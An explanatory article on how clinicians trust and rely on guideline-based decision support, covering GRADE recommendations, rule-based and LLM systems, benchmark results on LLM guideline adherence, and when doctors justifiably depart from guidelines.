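# Trust in guideline-following AI for medical decisions

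## Clinical guidelines, decision support systems and the meaning of trust

Many hospitals and clinics use software that advises doctors and nurses on diagnosis and treatment. Much of that advice follows clinical guidelines, which expert bodies write with a typical patient in mind. Clinicians remain responsible for their patients and must decide in each case whether to follow the advice.

A hypothetical 70-year-old man with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting obstruction of the airways, has become more breathless since his last visit. GOLD, an international COPD guideline, groups patients by the severity of their symptoms and steps up the treatment from group to group. A computer system reads the symptom score in the man's record, moves him up a group and recommends a beta agonist, a drug that relaxes the muscles around the airways. But he also has angina, chest pain that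 occurs when the heart muscle gets too little blood, and beta agonists can make the heart work harder. *ROAD2H*, a project that built such a system for COPD patients with heart or kidney disease, gives beta agonists and angina as an example of a treatment that a second illness can rule out. The system has applied the guideline's steps correctly, but its advice may still harm him. His doctor can follow the recommendation or override it.

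### What a guideline is and how firmly it recommends

A clinical guideline is a set of recommendations for diagnosing or treating a condition, which an expert body issues after reviewing the evidence. The standard definition comes from the Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011), a study that the US Congress requested. In 1990 the Institute had defined guidelines as "systematically developed statements" that help clinicians and patients decide. By 2011 thousands of guidelines of very uneven quality were in circulation. The report cited a study of the American obstetricians' practice bulletins in which good and consistent scientific evidence supported only 29 percent of the recommendations. The 2011 definition added two requirements: a systematic review, meaning a search and appraisal of the studies by methods fixed in advance, and an assessment of the benefits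 and harms of the alternatives.

Many guideline panels rate their evidence with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). *Co-produced evidence-based recommendations for cascade screening and secondary prevention*, a 2026 guideline for the relatives of people with a disease of the aorta, describes the procedure. For each outcome, such as death or a side effect, evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty and observational evidence at low. The panel then takes off one or two levels for serious flaws: a risk of bias in the studies, results that disagree, evidence that bears only indirectly on the question, imprecise estimates, or signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished. Observational evidence can also move up, for instance when the effect is very large or grows with the dose. The result is one of four grades. *The European Multidisciplinary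 Evidence‐Based Guideline on Pancreatic Cancer* defines high certainty as meaning that the true effect lies close to the estimate, and very low certainty as meaning that it is likely to be substantially different.

Indirectness is the flaw that matters for the man with angina. The guideline grades the certainty of the evidence for the typical patient. If the trials of a COPD drug excluded people with heart disease, their results may be highly certain for the patients who took part but much less certain for him.

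A panel next decides how strongly to recommend a treatment. In *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025), a recommendation is strong when the treatment's desirable consequences clearly outweigh the undesirable ones, and conditional (or weak) when the balance is less clear. The decision also depends on the certainty of the evidence, the burdens of treatment and what patients value. In general, a panel should make a strong recommendation only when the evidence is of high or moderate certainty.

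The *European society for organ transplantation clinical practice guideline on prevention and treatment* of chronic lung transplant failure explains what the distinction means in practice. A strong recommendation ("we recommend") reflects a judgement that all or almost all informed people would follow it, and most patients should get the treatment. A conditional one ("we suggest") reflects a judgement that most informed people would choose the treatment but a substantial number would not, so the clinician should take the time to find out what this patient would choose. NICE, which issues national guidelines in England, instead writes "offer" when the evidence of benefit is clear and strong, and "consider" when the benefit is less certain. Software that turns both verbs into the same alert hides how certain the benefit is.

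For hay fever, Sousa‐Pinto, Bousquet and colleagues (2025), in *Allergic Rhinitis and Its Impact on Asthma (ARIA)‐EAACI Guidelines*, strongly recommend a steroid nasal spray over no treatment. They only suggest the steroid spray over an antihistamine spray, since the two work about equally well, and they add that clinicians may consider the antihistamine for patients with glaucoma or nosebleeds. Both recommendations rest on evidence of moderate certainty, so a reader cannot infer from the certainty rating how strong a recommendation is or how much discretion the panel meant to leave.

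Clinicians may depart from even a strong recommendation. NICE describes its guidelines as "advisory rather than compulsory" and expects that some recommendations will not suit a particular patient. It also expects professionals to take the guideline fully into account, so a clinician who departs from it needs a reason. If that reason holds for the patient, the departure is a justified deviation. Such reasons are common when a patient has several illnesses. According to *The multimorbidity interaction severity index (MISI)*, a study of how treatments for different diseases conflict, guideline panels have mostly worked on one disease at a time, using studies that excluded or under-represented people with more than one. Pardoux and Kerasidou (2025) argue in *Compliance with Clinical Guidelines and AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* that because guidelines are only recommendations, it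 would be undesirable to build systems that can only follow them, an approach known as compliance by design.

### Three kinds of decision support

A clinical decision support system is software that gives clinicians patient-specific advice, alerts or predictions. The oldest kind uses rules written by hand. The classic example is MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed at Stanford University in the 1970s to identify the bacteria behind serious infections and propose antibiotics. The doctor typed in answers to a series of questions, and the program worked through several hundred if-then rules. One rule was roughly this: if the infection is in the blood, the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body and the organism probably entered through the gut, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that the organism is *Bacteroides*. The 0.7 was the experts' confidence in that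 conclusion, on a scale from −1 to 1. When two rules supported the same organism, the program multiplied the second number by the difference between 1 and the first, then added the result to the first, so 0.7 and 0.6 gave 0.7 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.88. Doctors could ask to see the rules behind the program's reasoning.

MYCIN never entered routine care. Pardoux and Kerasidou report that expert systems of this type generally did poorly in the clinic because their builders paid too little attention to what users needed, and because much of what experts know is hard to write down as rules. The advantage of these systems is that they are predictable, since the same patient data always produce the same advice, and a person can read the rule that produced it. But a rule-based COPD system will not account for angina unless somebody has written a rule about it.

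In the second kind of system, developers train a model on data from past patients, and it learns statistical patterns that link inputs, such as a scan or blood results, to outputs, such as a diagnosis. The first such systems used medical images, and newer ones draw on whole health records. These models need not be based on any guideline. Pardoux and Kerasidou give the example of a clinic that does not yet have a new drug recommended by the guideline. A model trained on that clinic's records has seen no cases involving the drug, so its advice cannot fully comply with the guideline, though it may still pick out the best treatment the clinic has. Such models also make mistakes on groups of patients who were rare in the training data, and the output may not warn the user that a patient belongs to one of these groups.

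Large language models (LLMs) are the third kind. They are trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions and write in ordinary language. A clinician can describe the man with COPD in a few sentences, including his angina, and the model can take the angina into account even though nobody wrote a rule for it. Many systems first retrieve guidelines or studies and base their answers on them. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) describes LLMs that also work as agents. When asked to optimise a patient's blood-thinning treatment, such an agent can look up the guideline, assess the risk of bleeding, check for drug interactions and propose a monitoring schedule, while a clinician approves the high-risk decisions. This flexibility makes LLMs somewhat less predictable. The same question can produce different answers, and an LLM can present made-up information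 as fluently as facts.

Clinicians have adopted these tools quickly. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72 percent of responding US physicians had at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48 percent in 2024. (The association's headline figure of 81 percent includes those who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered.) Much of this use was for paperwork, but the most common task, at 39 percent, was summarizing medical research and standards of care, compared with 17 percent for help with diagnosis. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (2026) examines one platform, OpenEvidence, which had 703,265 active users in June 2026. Just over half of the queries concerned clinical decisions, and clinicians often asked about fields outside their own specialty, where they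 are presumably least able to notice a bad answer.

### Trust, reliance, trustworthiness and deference

Trust is a willingness to depend on a person or system that could let one down. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Trust in Healthcare* (Asan, Bayrak and Choudhury, 2020) divides trust between people into beliefs about the other person's benevolence, integrity and ability. Software may have no intentions, which would leave ability as the main thing to judge. Some philosophers doubt that "trust" is the right word for an attitude to a machine.

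Reliance is acting on a system's advice, whatever one feels about the system. An observer can measure reliance by counting prescriptions and test orders, but has to ask clinicians whether they trust the system. A junior doctor on a night shift may rely on a sepsis alert without trusting it, ordering the antibiotics because the ward's protocol requires it. Survey results hint that something similar is common. Business Standard's *Clinicians embrace AI tools, but hospitals lag on training, governance* reports on a 2026 survey by the publisher Elsevier of 2,757 doctors and nurses in 118 countries, in which 49 percent used AI for work but only 37 percent called AI tools trustworthy. At least 12 percent of the sample therefore used AI without calling it trustworthy. Use is a looser notion than reliance, though, since a clinician can read an answer and discard it.

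Trustworthiness consists of the properties of a person or system that make depending on it reasonable, and users can completely trust a system that lacks them. Asan and colleagues mention a model for detecting skin cancer whose developers drew less than 5 percent of the training data from dark-skinned patients. Suppose a dermatologist comes to trust this model after it performs well for a year on mostly white patients. The dermatologist then also trusts it for a patient with dark skin, although that year of results does not justify doing so. Trustworthiness is therefore relative to a task and a group of patients, and a single accuracy figure for a system cannot establish it.

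Deference is adopting the system's recommendation in place of one's own judgement, which makes it narrower than reliance. A doctor who works through the case of the man with COPD, checks the system's advice against his angina and then prescribes what it proposed has relied on the advice, but would have deferred only by signing the prescription because the system proposed it. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes clinicians as moving from decision-maker to reviewer, accepting, rejecting or revising what an AI tool has produced. This protects patients only while clinicians actually review the output. Under time pressure they can lapse into automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking.

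### The four possible outcomes

Any single recommendation is either right or wrong for the patient, and the clinician either follows it or rejects it.

| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right for this patient** | Right advice followed: the patient gets suitable care | Right advice rejected: the patient loses the benefit of good advice |
| **Advice is wrong for this patient** | Wrong advice followed: an error of commission | Wrong advice rejected: the clinician prevents the error |

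"Right" here means right for the patient, given what the clinician could have known at the time, whether or not the advice follows the guideline. The beta agonist for the man with angina therefore belongs in the bottom row, although the system applied the guideline correctly, and a doctor who rejects it is making a justified deviation. The table has no cell for errors of omission, in which the clinician misses a problem because the system did not flag it, since these involve no advice.

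Asan and colleagues argue that the most trusting user does not necessarily make the best decisions. A more sceptical user may do better or worse, depending on how well they can tell good advice from bad. Suppose a system gives 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right. A clinician who follows them all treats 90 patients correctly. A second clinician catches 8 of the 10 wrong recommendations but also rejects 9 of the right ones, and so treats 81 + 8 = 89 patients correctly, one fewer than the first. Had the second clinician rejected only 4 of the right ones, the total would have been 94. Calibrated reliance, which means following a system when it is likely to be right and not when it is likely to be wrong, raises the total. This calculation assumes that every rejected error leads to the correct treatment and that all mistakes are equally bad. In practice, some mistakes are worse than others.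 Someone who needlessly turns down a nasal spray sneezes for longer, while the wrong inhaler could set off an attack of angina.

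## How AI systems are made to follow guidelines

Guideline panels write for readers who know medicine. Before software can apply a guideline, either a programmer has to link each term to data in the patient's record, or a language model has to interpret the guideline for each patient. Both methods can produce advice the panel did not intend.

### From a guideline sentence to a recommendation

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that allows clots to form in the heart, and a clot that reaches the brain causes a stroke. Anticoagulants, or blood thinners, prevent most of these strokes but can cause serious bleeding, so panels recommend them only above a certain risk of stroke. The European Society of Cardiology's 2024 guideline estimates that risk with a points score, CHA₂DS₂-VA. It recommends an anticoagulant at 2 points or more and advises clinicians to consider one at 1 point.

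A programmer might write the rule as "if the patient has atrial fibrillation and scores at least 2, recommend an anticoagulant." Patients with a mechanical heart valve or a badly narrowed mitral valve need a separate rule, since they should get an anticoagulant whatever their score. Suppose the 70-year-old man with COPD and angina also has atrial fibrillation. He takes amlodipine for the angina and has never had high blood pressure.

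| Item in the score | Points available | What his record contains | His points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 1 | No diagnosis | 0 |
| High blood pressure | 1 | No diagnosis, but a prescription for amlodipine | 0 |
| Age | 1 from 65 to 74, 2 from 75 | 70 | 1 |
| Diabetes | 1 | No diagnosis | 0 |
| Earlier stroke or clot | 2 | None | 0 |
| Vascular disease | 1 | Angina | 1 |
| **Total** | | | **2** |

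A doctor who knows him arrives at 2 points and recommends the drug, but a program may not. His record has no entry for "vascular disease", so the programmer has to list the diagnoses that count. The 2024 definition includes angina, but the original version of the score counted only a previous heart attack, peripheral artery disease and plaque in the aorta. With the older list the man scores 1, and the program only suggests considering the drug when it should recommend it. A program can also add a point wrongly. Patients who take drugs for high blood pressure get a point, and a program that searches his prescriptions for such drugs will find amlodipine, which doctors prescribe for angina as well as high blood pressure. A program with both faults misses the angina, counts the amlodipine and arrives at 2. Its recommendation is correct for partly wrong reasons, so a test of the recommendation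 alone would not reveal the faults.

Other information is lost because the rule has no place for it. The score has no item for frailty, so a man who has fallen four times this year gets the same advice as one who plays tennis. The falls may appear only in a nurse's free-text note. The rule also leaves out his preferences. He may fear a disabling stroke above everything else, or he may have watched a relative bleed to death on a blood thinner. A panel can leave these matters for the doctor and patient to discuss, but the if-then rule only returns "start anticoagulant". A programmer could add a field for frailty, but would then have to invent a cut-off that the panel never set.

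### Compliance by design

A hospital worried about bad advice from AI might insist that its systems never depart from the guideline. This is called compliance by design, a term from research on business software. Pardoux and Kerasidou take the definition from a 2008 paper by Sackmann and colleagues, who described a preventive approach that enforces desired behaviour. A system complies by design with a set of rules if it cannot do anything the rules do not permit. Compliance by detection, in contrast, finds irregular cases after they have happened, as an auditor does. The preventive approach is appealing for some rules, such as the rule against recommending penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it.

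One way to build such a system is to train it only on the records of patients whose treatment followed the guideline, in the hope that it will recommend only such treatment. Pardoux and Kerasidou know of no database that contains only compliant cases. Even with one, they argue, some models could still make things up, as LLMs do, because training makes certain outputs more likely without ruling out others. Guidelines also change, so treatment that complied in 2019 may violate the 2024 version. Finally, using only compliant cases would exclude every justified deviation. If a doctor had a good reason to withhold an anticoagulant, for example, the model could not learn from that case when to depart from the guideline.

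The other route is to check each output against the guideline before the clinician sees it. Someone first turns the guideline into a formal description of the permitted steps. The software then puts the proposed treatment into the same form, compares the two and holds back whatever does not match. Unlike selective training, this can guarantee that outputs comply with the formal description, but not with the guideline itself, because the description may contain the same mistakes as the anticoagulant rule. The description also needs revising whenever the guideline or the medical consensus changes. Pardoux and Kerasidou consider it technically possible to link new guidelines automatically to software already in use, but nobody has developed such a link.

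Covering all the relevant guidelines is a harder problem. Existing checks deal with only a few sections of individual guidelines, while a general-purpose assistant would need to comply with many guidelines at once. Guidelines also do not cover every case and sometimes contradict basic medical knowledge. A checker that requires advice to agree with both will block advice that agrees with only one, and may leave no advice to show for a patient with several illnesses. Partly for this reason, Pardoux and Kerasidou would have the software label non-compliant advice instead of suppressing it.

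### What language models absorb in training

An LLM can apply guidelines without hand-written rules because its training text probably included many guidelines. That text also included textbooks, news articles and earlier editions of the same guidelines, and the model has no reliable record of which source each statement came from.

Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, measured how well eight models use the clinical guidelines they have absorbed. Their benchmark, CPGBench, draws on 3,418 guidelines from nine countries and regions and two international organisations. GPT-4o extracted 32,155 recommendations from these guidelines. Another LLM, DeepSeek-R1, then wrote a conversation for each recommendation in which a doctor applies it to a patient. In the detection task, the tested model received the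 whole conversation and had to list the guideline recommendations in it. In the adherence task, the model received the conversation only up to the point just before the doctor gives the recommendation, and wrote the next reply without any instruction to follow a guideline.

The models, released between April 2024 and August 2025, detected 71.1 to 89.6 percent of the recommendations. Adherence was much lower, ranging from 21.8 percent for Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to 63.2 percent for GPT-5. It was slightly lower still on the 6,632 safety-critical recommendations, where an omission or delay could cause severe harm or death within days, at 16.7 percent for Llama 3 8B and 61.3 percent for GPT-5.

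The detection task places the recommendation in front of the model, which can pick it out without having known it beforehand. The difference therefore may not show the gap that Tan and colleagues see between knowing guidelines and applying them. Naming the guideline that a recommendation comes from is a better test of memory, and the models gave the correct title for only 3.6 to 29.7 percent of recommendations. A clinician checking the advice therefore cannot depend on the reference the model gives.

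The adherence figures depend heavily on how the researchers scored them. GPT-4o scored each reply 1 if it covered the key content of the recommendation and 0 if it did not. Some of its scoring instructions were lenient. When a guideline advised against a treatment, a reply passed if it did not recommend that treatment. One reply that mentioned immunotherapy in general got credit for recommending tebentafusp, a specific drug for an eye cancer. But each model had only one turn, so a model that began with a sensible question could fail on a recommendation it would have made in its next turn.

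Clinicians and medical students also scored a sample of 600 replies and gave half marks to about 44 percent of them. GPT-4o graded more than half of those as failures. By these figures, most of the replies that GPT-4o failed were partly right according to the human raters, so an adherence rate of 63 percent does not mean that the other 37 percent of replies contained wrong advice.

Tan and colleagues also looked at 20 cases in which GPT-4o had followed guidelines published after its release. Sometimes the new edition had kept old advice, such as a yearly flu vaccination for everyone over six months old, which the model could have learned from its training text. Repeating advice from that text can harm patients when a panel changes its recommendations, because the text then contains years of superseded advice.

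Newer models still often make the wrong decision. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models released between June 2025 and April 2026. The test includes 1,586 decision points from the cancer guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), a US alliance of cancer centres. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the right decision most often, at 37 percent. GPT-5.5 came sixth with 30 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came last with 16 percent. Thirty-six percent of the items were not solved by any of the nine models.

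These scores are lower than those on CPGBench, but the tests are too different to show that models have become worse. Zhang and colleagues scored answers with a fixed program that compares the model's decision and wording with the guideline's. It gives many answers only partial credit, though two oncologists who reviewed a sample mostly agreed with its grading. Many questions also concern points where a hasty answer is wrong. In 348 of them, the correct response is to ask for missing information, such as the genetic profile that determines which drugs can work against a bowel cancer. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview proceeded unsafely three to five times as often as the other seven models. In 3 to 9 percent of all items, depending on the model, the reasoning contained the correct next step but the final answer did not commit to it.

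### Supplying the guideline text

Developers can have software look up the guideline when a question arrives, instead of relying on what the model learned in training. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software cuts the guidelines into passages in advance and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the question in the same way, then gives the model the question and the passages with the most similar numbers. A hospital can update the system by replacing a document, without retraining the model, and the clinician can read the passage behind an answer.

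*Clean & Clear* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2025) describes a more cautious chatbot for the local guidelines of University College London Hospital. The LLM identifies the topic of the question and then the numbers of the relevant lines, and the chatbot shows the doctor those lines as the hospital wrote them instead of writing an answer. In an automatic test on six guidelines, the chatbot found every relevant line, but on average only 43 percent of the lines it returned were relevant. For questions about a hot swollen joint, the figure was 10 percent.

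Seven doctors then tried the chatbot. They took about 90 seconds to answer three fixed questions by hand, including finding the guideline on the hospital's intranet, and 34 seconds with the chatbot. They recorded two major omissions, which nobody had expected from the automatic test. That test ran each request five times, while the doctors ran theirs once. A system like this cannot invent a dose, but it leaves the doctor to do all the work of applying the guideline.

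When the model does write the answer, it may not use the right passage properly even when it has it. *CARE-RAG* (Potluri, Rasgon and colleagues, 2025) tested LLMs on 33 questions about the guidelines for written exposure therapy, in which people with post-traumatic stress disorder write about their trauma. The models received either the right passages, the right passages mixed with distracting ones, or misleading passages alone. Most models got every multiple-choice question right. On the yes/no questions, all but one scored between 50 and 90 percent.

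No model correctly answered every question that required reasoning. Many, for instance, answered that the therapist could give feedback on the patient's writing in the first session. Therapists typically don't do this, although they may comment on how long the patient wrote or whether the handwriting is legible. There were only ten yes/no questions, so a single answer could shift a score by ten points. The clinical reviewers also pointed out that a model might fail such a question and still behave correctly in a session.

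A much larger test supports the same conclusion. In *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave each model the guideline itself, so the model didn't have to retrieve it. Their benchmark, MEGA-CDP, started from 2,274 English and Chinese guidelines. GPT-5.2 turned each guideline into a decision tree and wrote a case for every path through it, so that the guideline contained everything needed to solve the case. The researchers tested 16 models on 7,458 of these cases.

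Given all the facts in a single vignette, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the right decision in 75 percent of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 65 percent and GPT-5.4 in 63 percent. When the models had to ask for the facts one question at a time, as a doctor does, the figures fell to 45, 29 and 24 percent. Formatting problems may explain some of the drop, since GPT-5.4 and Gemini completed only about three quarters of the dialogues in the required form. But Claude completed 99 percent of them and still got most cases wrong.

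Chen and colleagues also checked whether the models followed the guideline's steps. A judge model compared each step the tested model took with each step on the guideline's path and scored the match from 0 to 1. An algorithm then paired the steps, keeping both sequences in order, to minimize the total mismatch (1 minus the match score for each pair). The average mismatch across pairs ranges from 0, a perfect match, to 1, no match. With single vignettes, GPT-5.4 had the lowest average mismatch, 0.28. Qwen3-235B, an open Chinese model, scored 0.41 but made the right decision more often, in 76 percent of cases.

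A model can therefore be accurate without following the steps. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 left out steps, added unnecessary ones, skipped ahead and reversed the order, yet reached the correct decision. Like the anticoagulant program whose two faults cancelled out, a model that succeeds this way may fail on a patient for whom the missing step matters.

### Letting fixed rules decide

If LLMs read medical records better than they follow decision trees, a developer can use an LLM for the reading and a separate program for the tree. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) describes such a system, called MedDEx. An LLM first reads the record and fills in a fixed list of facts, choosing each value from a permitted set. A rule engine, which contains no LLM, then calculates whatever follows from those facts, such as the stage of a cancer, and follows the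 guideline's decision tree. Finally, the LLM writes the recommendation, choosing only among the options the rules leave open. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 helped write the code for the rules, and the researchers tested and reviewed the code before the experiments.

For the man with atrial fibrillation, the LLM would read in a clinic letter that he takes amlodipine for angina. It would record angina as present and high blood pressure as absent, and the rules would add up the points. This could prevent both mistakes that a simple search of his record might make.

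Lu and colleagues tested MedDEx with small open LLMs of 7 to 8 billion parameters. On the MEGA-CDP cases, adding the rules raised the share of correct conclusions from 83 to 96 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 74 to 92 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. These figures are not comparable with Chen and colleagues' results, in which Qwen3-8B alone scored only 61 percent. On MedGUIDE, a multiple-choice test based on decision trees from cancer guidelines, the rules raised Qwen3-8B's score only from 68.8 to 69.7 percent. The rules can leave more than one permissible answer, and the LLM then has to choose among them.

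A lung cancer experiment isolates the effect of the rules more clearly, because the LLM and the rule engine received the same patient facts and the correct cancer stage. The rule engine chose the treatment scenario that matched the clinicians' plan in 80 percent of cases. The LLM did so in 60 percent when its prompt included the guideline's criteria for each scenario. Asking it to reason step by step did not help (58 percent), and adding nine worked examples reduced the figure to 35 percent.

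A rule engine's recommendations depend on the accuracy of the facts it receives. When Lu and colleagues replaced the fixed list with a free-text summary and let the LLM estimate the cancer stage, the same rule engine matched the clinicians' plans in 25 percent of cases instead of 67 percent. Even the full system identified the exact stage of a lung cancer in only 18 to 32 percent of cases, depending on the model and language. That was better than every alternative they tried, but it is still unreliable input for a decision tree that branches on the stage.

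Larger models might extract the facts more accurately and gain less from the rules. The MEGA-CDP cases also favour a rule engine because GPT-5.2 wrote them from the guidelines' decision trees, which include every fact that affects the answer. But the anticoagulant rule doesn't include frailty. If the rules return "anticoagulant" as the only option, the LLM has nothing else to recommend, even if it reads about the man's four falls.

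### Too strict or too unreliable

A decision support system can fail this man by applying the rule when his frailty is a reason not to, or by failing to apply it correctly. Researchers have mostly measured the second kind of failure. Guideline benchmarks such as CPGBench and MEGA-CDP treat the guideline's answer as correct, so they would count a justified deviation as an error and give full marks to a system that followed every recommendation regardless of the patient. The concern that systems apply rules too strictly rests mainly on arguments like Pardoux and Kerasidou's and on how rule-based software works.

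The second part of Zhang and colleagues' test, which comes closer to the question, uses 419 items from published case reports on bowel cancer. The correct answer is the treatment that the patient's doctors gave. Journals tend to publish unusual cases, so these treatments often differ from the standard ones. The nine models matched the doctors in 20 to 34 percent of cases. The models may have stuck too closely to standard treatment, but a mismatch with one team's choice does not prove that they did, or that the team was right.

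A system that follows rules strictly makes mistakes when a patient has a relevant characteristic that the rule leaves out. Because the system is predictable, a doctor can learn where it goes wrong. For example, a doctor who knows that the anticoagulant rule ignores frailty can rely on the system's advice for robust patients and reconsider it for frail ones.

An unreliable system's mistakes are hard to predict from the patient's characteristics. An LLM may skip a guideline step for a typical patient, then get it right when someone asks again. Its average accuracy indicates how often to expect mistakes, but not for which patients. To catch them, the doctor has to check the advice against the guideline, which takes up much of the time the system was meant to save.

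A hybrid such as MedDEx can have both faults, since its rules are strict and it can misread the record. The doctor would need to check that the extracted facts are correct, which is quick if the screen lists them, and that nothing important about the patient is missing.

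## When following the guideline is wrong for the patient

A system can read the record correctly, apply every step of the guideline and still recommend something that harms the patient, because the patient differs from those the guideline was written for. Doctors handle such cases by departing from the guideline, but they also depart from it by mistake. A system that always follows the guideline prevents both.

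### Where the guideline does not fit

The best-known example of conflicting guidelines is in *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Quality of Care for Older Patients With Multiple Comorbid Diseases* (Boyd et al., 2005), which describes a hypothetical 79-year-old woman with COPD, type 2 diabetes, high blood pressure, osteoporosis and osteoarthritis. If her doctors followed the guideline for each disease, she would take 12 drugs in 19 doses, spread over five times of day, at a cost of $406 a month. She would also have to keep up a complicated programme of diet, exercise and other self-care.

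Each of the 12 prescriptions follows a guideline. But 12 drugs form 66 pairs, any of which might interact, and a panel writing about one disease considers only a few of those pairs. A drug for one disease can also worsen another, as when an anti-inflammatory painkiller for arthritis raises blood pressure. Most of the guidelines that Boyd and colleagues examined did not discuss how to adapt the advice for older people with several diseases. Software that checked each prescription against the guideline for its disease would approve all 12 drugs, and would flag the omission if the doctor dropped one.

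Doctors often object that a guideline is wrong for a particular patient. For *Why don't physicians adhere to guideline recommendations in practice?* (2009), Lugtenberg, Zegers-van Schaick and colleagues discussed 56 key recommendations from 12 Dutch guidelines with 30 general practitioners (GPs). For 57 percent of the recommendations, GPs objected that the advice did not apply to some of their patients, such as those with other illnesses, or that the harms could outweigh the benefits.

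Other patients have a problem that no official document covers. *Position* (Kaul and Khurshid, 2026), which argues for training medical AI on treatment outcomes, describes a 28-year-old woman who was hospitalised nine times in a year with an inflamed pancreas. She had one altered copy of the gene involved in cystic fibrosis but had not been diagnosed with the disease. Her doctors tried ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, and the attacks stopped. Kaul and Khurshid turned the case into a multiple-choice question and had Google's Gemini check the possible answers against the drug's official US label, which does not discuss such uses. Gemini accepted the answer that ivacaftor would be ineffective. When given the published case report, it chose the correct answer, "effective, with low certainty". It still rejected the drug for an invented patient whose illness seemed to come from alcohol, so the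 case report had not simply biased it towards the drug. The test used a drug label rather than a guideline, but a system restricted to guidelines would have the same gap.

Guidelines also go out of date, because a panel may take years to revise one. The Dutch GPs considered 14 percent of the recommendations incomplete or outdated. In the 2024 review *Clinicians' and Patients' Experiences and Perceptions on the Prevention and Management* of surgical wound infections, doctors and nurses reported knowingly departing from hospital guidelines for similar reasons. Software can keep applying an outdated guideline. Kaul and Khurshid examined a treatment plan from OpenEvidence, the platform for clinicians. The plan relied on a 2018 guideline and disregarded more precise laboratory measurements in the patient's record. They criticise the reasoning but leave open whether the plan was wrong.

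Sometimes the recommended care is not available. *Management of chronic spontaneous urticaria*, an international survey of doctors who treat long-lasting hives, found that the most common reason Latin American doctors gave for departing from guidelines was that they could not carry out some of the recommendations in their country. Recommended tests can be impractical in rich countries too. The Dutch GPs reported that the recommended urine culture did not work well in out-of-hours services. A system that can only repeat the recommendation cannot help a doctor who needs to know the best available alternative.

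Finally, a patient may not want what the guideline recommends. GPs in the Dutch study mentioned such conflicts for a quarter of the recommendations. Boyd's imaginary patient might accept a slightly higher risk of a fracture to take fewer pills. Pardoux and Kerasidou point out that every recommendation is designed to maximise something, such as life expectancy or quality-adjusted life expectancy, and that software should make clear which. Otherwise, a patient with different priorities can receive advice that is correct only for someone else's goals. This may be part of what people mean when they complain of being treated as average.

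### How often doctors have a good reason

These examples show that some departures are justified, but not how many. A systematic review by Arts and colleagues, *Reasons for intentional guideline non-adherence* (2016), addressed the question. *Effects of a computerised guideline support tool on child healthcare professionals’ response* (Konijnendijk, Boere-Boonekamp and colleagues, 2019), a paper on suspected child abuse, summarises the review's conclusion that doctors often have valid reasons for deviating and that deliberate deviations can also result in good care. The review covered only deliberate departures, so its conclusion does not mean that most departures of all kinds are justified. Some doctors depart from a recommendation because they forgot it or had never heard of it, and they have no reason to give.

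Arts, Abu-Hanna and colleagues then tried to collect reasons as doctors made their decisions. *Effectiveness and usage of a decision support system to improve stroke prevention* (2017) reports their randomised trial with 39 Dutch GPs and 781 patients with atrial fibrillation. The software applied much the same rule as the anticoagulant program described earlier. When a patient's treatment differed from the guideline, a small notification appeared on the GP's screen, and clicking it opened the advice with buttons to accept or decline it. The researchers randomised whole practices to three groups: one saw no notifications about atrial fibrillation, one could decline the advice freely, and one had to type a reason for declining.

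The software had no measurable effect. At the end of the trial, 55 percent of patients in the practices with notifications received treatment in line with the guideline, compared with 50 percent in the control practices, a gap chance could easily explain (P = 0.23). The practices with notifications had started ahead, 50 percent to 42, so the control practices improved more. A new national guideline came out as the trial began, which may have raised adherence in both groups.

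The GPs hardly used the software. It showed 3,848 notifications during the trial, and they clicked on 188 (5 percent). They responded to 76, accepting the advice 32 times and declining it 44 times. GPs in the group that had to give reasons declined five times. Four of their reasons had nothing to do with the guideline or arose because the software had failed to detect that the patient was already taking warfarin, an anticoagulant. Arts and colleagues had expected GPs to often have valid reasons for declining, but the one usable reason left was not enough to confirm or refute this.

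Konijnendijk and colleagues handled the same problem by reading case records. They counted a step as followed if the professional had a valid reason for leaving it out, for example because abuse was no longer suspected or a professional outside the organisation had already taken the step. These omissions would count as failures in an ordinary adherence rate. With this method, adherence was between 80 and 100 percent for all but one of the seven recommended steps.

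Other studies suggest that some departures from guidelines are oversights. *Patient and physician related factors of adherence to evidence based guidelines* covered 501 patients in 58 Austrian general practices. Their treatment failed to meet 16.8 percent of 1,224 quality indicators, and doctors' lack of knowledge and patients' lack of awareness together accounted for about 70 percent of these failures. The Dutch GPs said they did not know the exact content of 46 percent of the key recommendations. In the urticaria survey, 44 percent of the doctors who departed from guidelines said they relied more on their own experience, and 30 percent found the recommended approach too simple for the disease. Experience may help a doctor notice that a patient is unusual, but generally preferring one's own experience does not justify departing from a guideline for a particular patient.

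The proportion of departures from a guideline that are justified probably varies widely between recommendations. It should be high for a drug that many patients with a second illness cannot take, and low for a simple check that doctors tend to forget. Researchers can measure it only if someone records why doctors depart from the guideline, and few doctors in Arts and colleagues' trial were willing to record their reasons during a consultation.

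### Showing the options that do not comply

Pardoux and Kerasidou conclude from such gaps that a system should not always follow the guideline, even if engineers could build one that did. Strict compliance could also make medicine more conservative, because the system would never show clinicians an option that the guideline does not yet include. A decision that follows the guideline is also not necessarily ethical, since the recommended treatment may conflict with the patient's values.

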